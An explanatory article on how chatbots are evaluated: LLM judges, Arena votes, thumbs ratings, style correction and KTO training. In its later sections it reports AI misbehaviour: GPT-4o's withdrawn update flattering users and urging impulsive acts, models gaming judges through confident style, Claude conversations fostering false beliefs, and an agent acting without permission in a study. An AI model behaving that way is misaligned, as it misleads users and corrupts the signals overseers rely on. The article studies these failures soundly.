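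The original and the rewrite should have tied, and they got identical scores 85–93% of the time, but the judges called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. A scale that hardly distinguished any responses could also produce identical scores, so the researchers tested responses that broke one or more rules. The judges could usually identify the better response with either format. When the worse response was more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, but scoring stayed about as accurate.

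In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of responses to open-ended questions and rewrote the one the judge had less preferred. The rewrite changed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the preference came from scores. This result is harder to interpret because tone can be part of an open-ended response's quality, and some verdicts would have changed if the judging had been repeated without the rewrite.

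Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depended on the type of pair. They used ordinary pairs of chatbot responses and "adversarial" pairs, in which the better-looking response failed to follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
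|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Four of the five judges did better with comparison on ordinary pairs and with scoring on adversarial ones. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with scoring on both. The gap between the two methods on adversarial pairs was smallest for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current models.

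The researchers also read 100 explanations that judges had written before choosing the wrong response. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

That finding led to PREPAIR, a method in which the judge first writes a critique of each response without seeing the other, then reads both critiques and picks a winner. On adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, about the same as with scores. When the model wrote both critiques while seeing both responses, its accuracy was only 68.7%, so keeping the responses apart seems to have helped more than writing critiques did. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%, which was still better than scoring.

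### Repetition and correctness

Some models keep repeating themselves after giving their final answer. Remeli and Hardt found that this superficial feature mattered only when correctness didn't settle the choice. They took answers without the repetition and added three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair.

When both answers were correct or both were wrong, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time before the repetition was added. This fell to 29% when A contained the repetition and rose to 81% when B did. When only one answer was correct, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance, though that test had only 108 pairs.

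The rater's dislike of repetition helped to rank the models, because less accurate models repeated themselves more. A ranking based only on pairs in which both answers were correct or both were wrong still had an average tau of 0.68 with true accuracy, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. But a developer could exploit this by stopping a weak model from repeating itself, which would improve its rank without making it more accurate.

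### Why both sets of results can hold

Rounding explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose a judge's impression of a response equals the response's quality out of 10, plus 0.3 if the response sounds confident. The judge rounds this impression to a whole number when asked for a score, but picks the response with the higher unrounded impression when asked to compare two.

| Pair | Impressions | Scores | Comparison |
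|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, same tone | A 7.3, B 7.0 | Tie at 7 | A, correctly |
| Equal quality, B sounds confident | A 7.0, B 7.3 | Tie at 7, correctly | B, because of its tone |
| A is slightly better, B sounds confident | A 7.2, B 7.4 | Tie at 7 | B, wrongly |
| A is much better, B sounds confident | A 8.4, B 6.4 | A, correctly | A, correctly |

A language model judge has the same bias in both formats. Yes-or-no judgements usually hide small differences between responses, whether in quality or in tone, while in a pairwise comparison any difference can decide the winner. Pairwise comparison therefore does better when small differences mostly reflect quality, and worse when someone has chosen or written the responses so that style favours the worse one.

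Rounding can't explain the whole difference between scoring and comparison. For the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by how likely the judge was to give it. This makes exact ties rare, but scoring still beat comparison. PREPAIR also worked better when the judge critiqued each response separately. Showing two responses together probably changes which qualities influence some judges' decisions. In one earlier experiment, human raters also gave more weight to length when they saw responses side by side.

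The test on ordinary pairs was less fair. The researchers used the judges' scores unadjusted, so tied scores may account for much of pairwise comparison's lead.

If the figures in the table held elsewhere, the best format would depend on how common adversarial pairs are. With GPT-4o mini, comparison was 5.5 points more accurate on ordinary pairs and 10.0 points less accurate on adversarial ones, so it would be more accurate overall if fewer than about 35% of pairs were adversarial. That threshold would be about 73% for GPT-4 and about 90% for GPT-4o.

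Single scores are also biased. Anand found that longer responses tended to get higher scores on three public sets of questions, and that length accounted for 13–17% of the variance between systems. Some human judgements showed the reverse pattern. Bansal and colleagues describe annotators who rated denser responses higher but, when comparing a pair, preferred the more accurate one.

### Checklists of yes-or-no questions

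A checklist replaces one overall verdict on a response with several yes-or-no questions, each about one requirement drawn from the user's request. In one request used by Tripathi and colleagues, the user asks for a three-paragraph explanation of how to pay taxes, with certain keywords and bullet points. A checklist for it could look like this, with invented weights and answers.

| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
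|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response explain the process correctly? | 3 | Yes | No |
| Does it have exactly three paragraphs? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain all the keywords? | 1 | No | Yes |
| Does it use bullet points in one paragraph? | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The score is the total weight of the items marked yes, divided by the total weight of all items. Response A gets 5/6, or 83%, and response B gets 3/6, or 50%. If every item had the same weight, both would get 75%. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how much an incorrect explanation matters compared with a missing keyword.

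Style has less influence on ratings when the items are concrete. A confident tone doesn't change how many paragraphs a response has or whether it contains a keyword, and a simple program can check both. An item such as "Is the explanation convincing?" would let style influence the rating again.

The main weakness of yes-or-no checklists is that they ignore whatever the checklist's writer left out. Two responses that meet every requirement get the same score, even if one is much clearer. Short checklists also produce many ties. If two responses each have an independent 80% chance of passing each of five equally weighted items, their totals will match 32% of the time. With 20 items, this falls to about 16%, but the judge has four times as many questions to answer.

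Anand tried a checklist while selecting questions for a new benchmark, but dropped it because it separated systems about four times worse than a single overall score from 0 to 5. This may be because the systems met most of the requirements and differed mainly in how well they met them. The trial was small, with five systems and one judge, and a different checklist could have done better.

### The order of options and criteria

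Judges can show position bias even when they see only one response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied scales in which the prompt lists each score with a description. The researchers rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then choose each of five positions 20% of the time. On one dataset, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias.

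Five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with three or five. Gemma 3 27B was the most biased with two, roughly as if it chose its favoured position 59% of the time instead of 50%. This doesn't show that yes-or-no items have the same problem, because the two options were descriptions taken from a longer scale, and a middling response might fit neither. It is usually much clearer whether a response contains a bullet point.

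When a prompt asked for scores on several qualities at once, moving a quality up or down the list also changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Xu and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no checklists, but a developer who puts many items in one prompt could check for the same effect by shuffling them. Asking about each item separately would avoid the effect but require more requests.

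Averaging a judge's scores over different orders of the score descriptions brought them closer to human ratings, mainly when the judge was strongly biased. Using three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from using ten, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%.

### Training a chatbot on a judge's answers

A judge's biases can do more damage in training than in a ranking, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. If developers randomise the order of responses, position bias mostly adds noise to the training labels, since it helps each response about equally often. But a preference for confident language favours the same kind of response in every comparison, whatever the order, so the chatbot can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate.

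Training may also make adversarial pairs more common. A judge that works well on ordinary responses can become less accurate as the chatbot learns to produce responses that look better than they are. Comparison would then lose some of its advantage over scores. Tripathi and colleagues showed that judges have this weakness by rewriting responses to be more assertive. They did not train a chatbot, so their results don't show how quickly one would learn to exploit it.

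Scores on a scale can also give unstable training signals. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over several orders of the score descriptions instead of using one fixed order, the top-ranked of four responses changed for 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may have occurred because averaging breaks ties between whole-number scores. Even so, a developer who trains a chatbot on the top-ranked responses would use different examples for those prompts depending on the scoring method.

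Developers also need to test the trained system in more than one format. For example, the reward model that Bansal and colleagues trained on comparisons did better only when people also judged by comparison.

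## Votes and thumbs ratings from people using deployed chatbots

Developers also collect both kinds of judgement from ordinary users, who answer only when they choose to. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on two responses to their own message, while users of a normal chatbot can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside a single response. A thumbs rating is a yes-or-no judgement without a stated question, so a thumbs-down can mean the response was wrong, rude or too long.

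### Who answers and how often

Chatbot Arena became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reports more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every 8.5 conversations. The voting rate must be higher in conversations that compare chatbots, because many conversations on the site involve only one chatbot.

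Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of those one-chatbot sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these comparisons include earlier conversation and more often involve long, difficult or coding requests. Arena discards the comparisons that users skip, so every counted vote has a winner, and the win rates leave out anyone who saw no difference or didn't want to decide.

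Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes how users compare responses during ordinary chats. The interface then encourages them to continue with the response they chose, so the choice can affect the rest of the conversation. Scale AI corrects its ranking for length, formatting and loading time, the last because users may favour the response that appears first.

Thumbs ratings are usually rare. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5–5% in deployed systems, with users rating responses on some topics 10 to 30 times as often as on others. Most of these ratings may be positive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up.

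Written reactions can be more negative than clicked ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, extremely negative messages outnumbered extremely positive ones by about seven to one. The two products and their users differ, but annoyed users may also be more likely than pleased ones to write a message instead of clicking a rating.

Neither votes nor thumbs come from a random sample of users or responses. For thumbs, the size of the problem depends on who clicks:

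odds of a thumbs-up = odds that a user is satisfied × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

If 80% of ratings are thumbs-up, the odds are 4 to 1. The share of users who are actually satisfied could still vary widely.

| Who clicks more often | Satisfied users |
|---|---|
| Both groups click equally often | 80% |
| Dissatisfied users, three times as often | 92% |
| Satisfied users, three times as often | 57% |

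Collecting more ratings doesn't narrow this range. Comparing two versions of a chatbot is safer, but only if the same kinds of users rate both. The thumbs-up share for Claude rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, while the share of rated conversations about software development fell. Better responses, a different mix of topics or both could explain the rise.

Votes have an advantage over thumbs ratings because the same user judges both responses to the same message, so a cheerful voter or an easy topic can't favour either system. Selection still affects which messages are included. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Defines "Best"?* that one overall score hides differences between types of message. Suppose system X beats system Y in 60% of comparisons about code and 45% of the rest. X wins 52.5% overall if half the messages are about code, but 48% if a fifth are.

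### What moves a vote

A vote doesn't come with a reason, but researchers can look for patterns across thousands of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, took about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations. GPT-4-Turbo rated each response on most of 29 properties, such as friendliness, and counted its errors. For each property i, the researchers recorded whether A did better (φᵢ = 1), the same (0) or worse (−1), then fitted a weight αᵢ:

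P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If A is better on only one property, i, its chance of winning is σ(αᵢ), so 50% means the property makes no difference. The table gives these chances for a response with fewer errors, averaged over types of message.

| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
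| Minor | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate | 52% | 58% |
| Severe | 63% | 76% |

Style can outweigh accuracy. Having fewer severe errors would, by itself, give a response a 63% chance of winning. But if its rival is better on two stylistic properties, each of which would give the rival a 57% chance by itself, the weights are 0.53 for the more accurate response and 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56 for the rival. The more accurate response then wins only 49% of the time.

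When users' messages expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion helped a response win more than any other property did. For most types of message, admitting limits was among the three properties that helped least. A more recent experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), found that explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it, but only when refusals were infrequent.

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models. But voters may have cared about errors without noticing them, since few people check every fact before voting. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is also uneven, because the same model labelled the errors and chose the winners. If it misclassified a true statement as false, that mistake would affect both its label and its choice, making it look more sensitive to errors.

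The researchers also tested whether a developer could use these patterns to win more comparisons. They told four chatbots to show the three properties that a judge liked most or least, and two of the researchers compared the results with GPT-4-Turbo's normal responses to 80 messages. The favoured properties raised win rates by 0 to 3.75 percentage points, or at most three messages out of 80, while the disliked ones lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo was far easier to influence as a judge, and the favoured properties raised GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with it from 50% to 82%.

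### Correcting a ranking for style

Arena adjusts for style by adding it to the model that produces the ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which for length alone works like this:

P(A chosen) = σ(q_A − q_B + γz), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The effect of length, γ, and the models' qualities are estimated together from the votes. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes 40 words against 20 count as a much bigger difference (z = 0.33) than 520 against 500 (z = 0.02). The full version also includes headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

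LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis of style. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Mildly negative was the only tone that did not beat neutral. Correcting for tone as well as style moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down, and Claude 3.7 up.

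These corrections estimate which model would win if both responses had the same style. They can also remove credit a model deserves, since a response may be longer because it explains a necessary step. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Smith and colleagues' experiment on response length came closer to such a trial, and its raters also favoured longer responses.

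Arena still maintained its style-corrected text ranking in 2026. A user pointed out in a Hugging Face discussion, *Text style control is out of sync*, that a new Gemini model was missing from the data, and Arena updated the data. For comparisons that interrupt a session with one chatbot, Arena also corrects for voters' bias towards the response on the left and towards models from the company whose chatbot they had already been using.

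In June 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The ranking uses signals such as retries, downloaded files and users' disapproval rather than votes alone. One score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

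### Training on thumbs without pairs

Many training methods need two responses to the same message, but a thumbs rating covers only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Training tries to raise the average value of the labelled responses:

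value = λ × σ(±β(r − z₀))

The sign is plus for a desirable response and minus for an undesirable one. The term r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot is to produce the response than it was before training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the chatbot's own responses, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and λ sets the weight of each kind of label.

Subtracting z₀ forces the chatbot to learn what makes a response desirable. With β = 0.1, r = 12 and z₀ = 2, a desirable response has a value of σ(1), or 0.73 if λ is 1. If r and z₀ both rise by 5, the value stays the same. Responses with r very far from z₀ also have almost no effect on training. This limits the harm from mistaken clicks, but it can prevent the chatbot from learning from correct labels that are hard to fit.

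Developers can use λ to adjust for the base rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the desirable responses a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, as in the Claude data, each thumbs-down would need 2.7 to 4 times the weight of a thumbs-up.

The researchers compared KTO with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs. They applied both methods to the same language model, using the same preference data.

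| Test | DPO, pairs | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 40.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 44.1% | 52.6% | 49.9% |
| General knowledge | 58.2% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| Programming | 30.1% | 30.9% | 30.7% |

KTO did much better on two tests and about the same on the other two. In another experiment, models trained with KTO on one response per message won 63.1% of comparisons with reference responses, against 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

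Ethayarajh and colleagues made all of these labels by splitting existing pairs, treating each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable, so none came from people clicking thumbs. They showed that a chatbot can learn well without seeing pairs, but they didn't test whether ratings from self-selected users are as useful as comparisons. KTO also can't correct for users who never click.

Later projects have chosen KTO mainly because it suits their data. *MR-Align* (2025), which tries to make reasoning models more factual, cites KTO's ability to handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar reason. These are good practical reasons to use single labels, whether or not such labels produce a better chatbot than pairs do.

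### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, thumbs ratings contributed to the well-known failure of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably made the problem worse.

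Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between responses shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results suggested that users liked the model, and most of the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

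The case shows that a harmful change can pass both kinds of user test. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices both measured what users liked at that moment, and many people like to hear that they are right. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Li, Zhou and colleagues analysed, users had already favoured responses that supported their opinions, so the weakness isn't limited to thumbs ratings.

OpenAI changed several things together, so this one case can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery. It also did not publish separate results for thumbs and side-by-side choices, so support for the changes may have been weaker in one than in the other. To measure the effect of thumbs, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without that signal and compare how often each version flattered users.

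### Approval now and regret later

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two can differ because users often rate advice before trying it.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to find conversations with Claude that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But the share was well below average when a conversation contained signs that users had already acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then wrote that they regretted it.

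This pattern fits the idea that approval comes first and regret later, but the researchers didn't follow the same users over time. They often identified the second group by its expressions of regret, so its low ratings are to be expected. They also couldn't see how users would have rated a more cautious response to the same message.

A further test suggests that training need not amplify the problem. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to each of 360 messages designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the response that a standard reward model scored highest did not much change how often this happened. That model was trained to give higher scores for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, whereas thumbs ratings don't measure these qualities separately.

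Users can also have mixed feelings from the start. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students generally rated an AI agent's work as successful but disliked that it had acted without permission. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of an email task. That task also had the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other four), which may partly reflect their discomfort.

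A direct test would ask users about the same advice immediately and again after they had acted on it. The three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated a choice between two texts, so it measured how stable people's preferences were, not how well the advice worked. Later ratings would also miss some harm, because most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.
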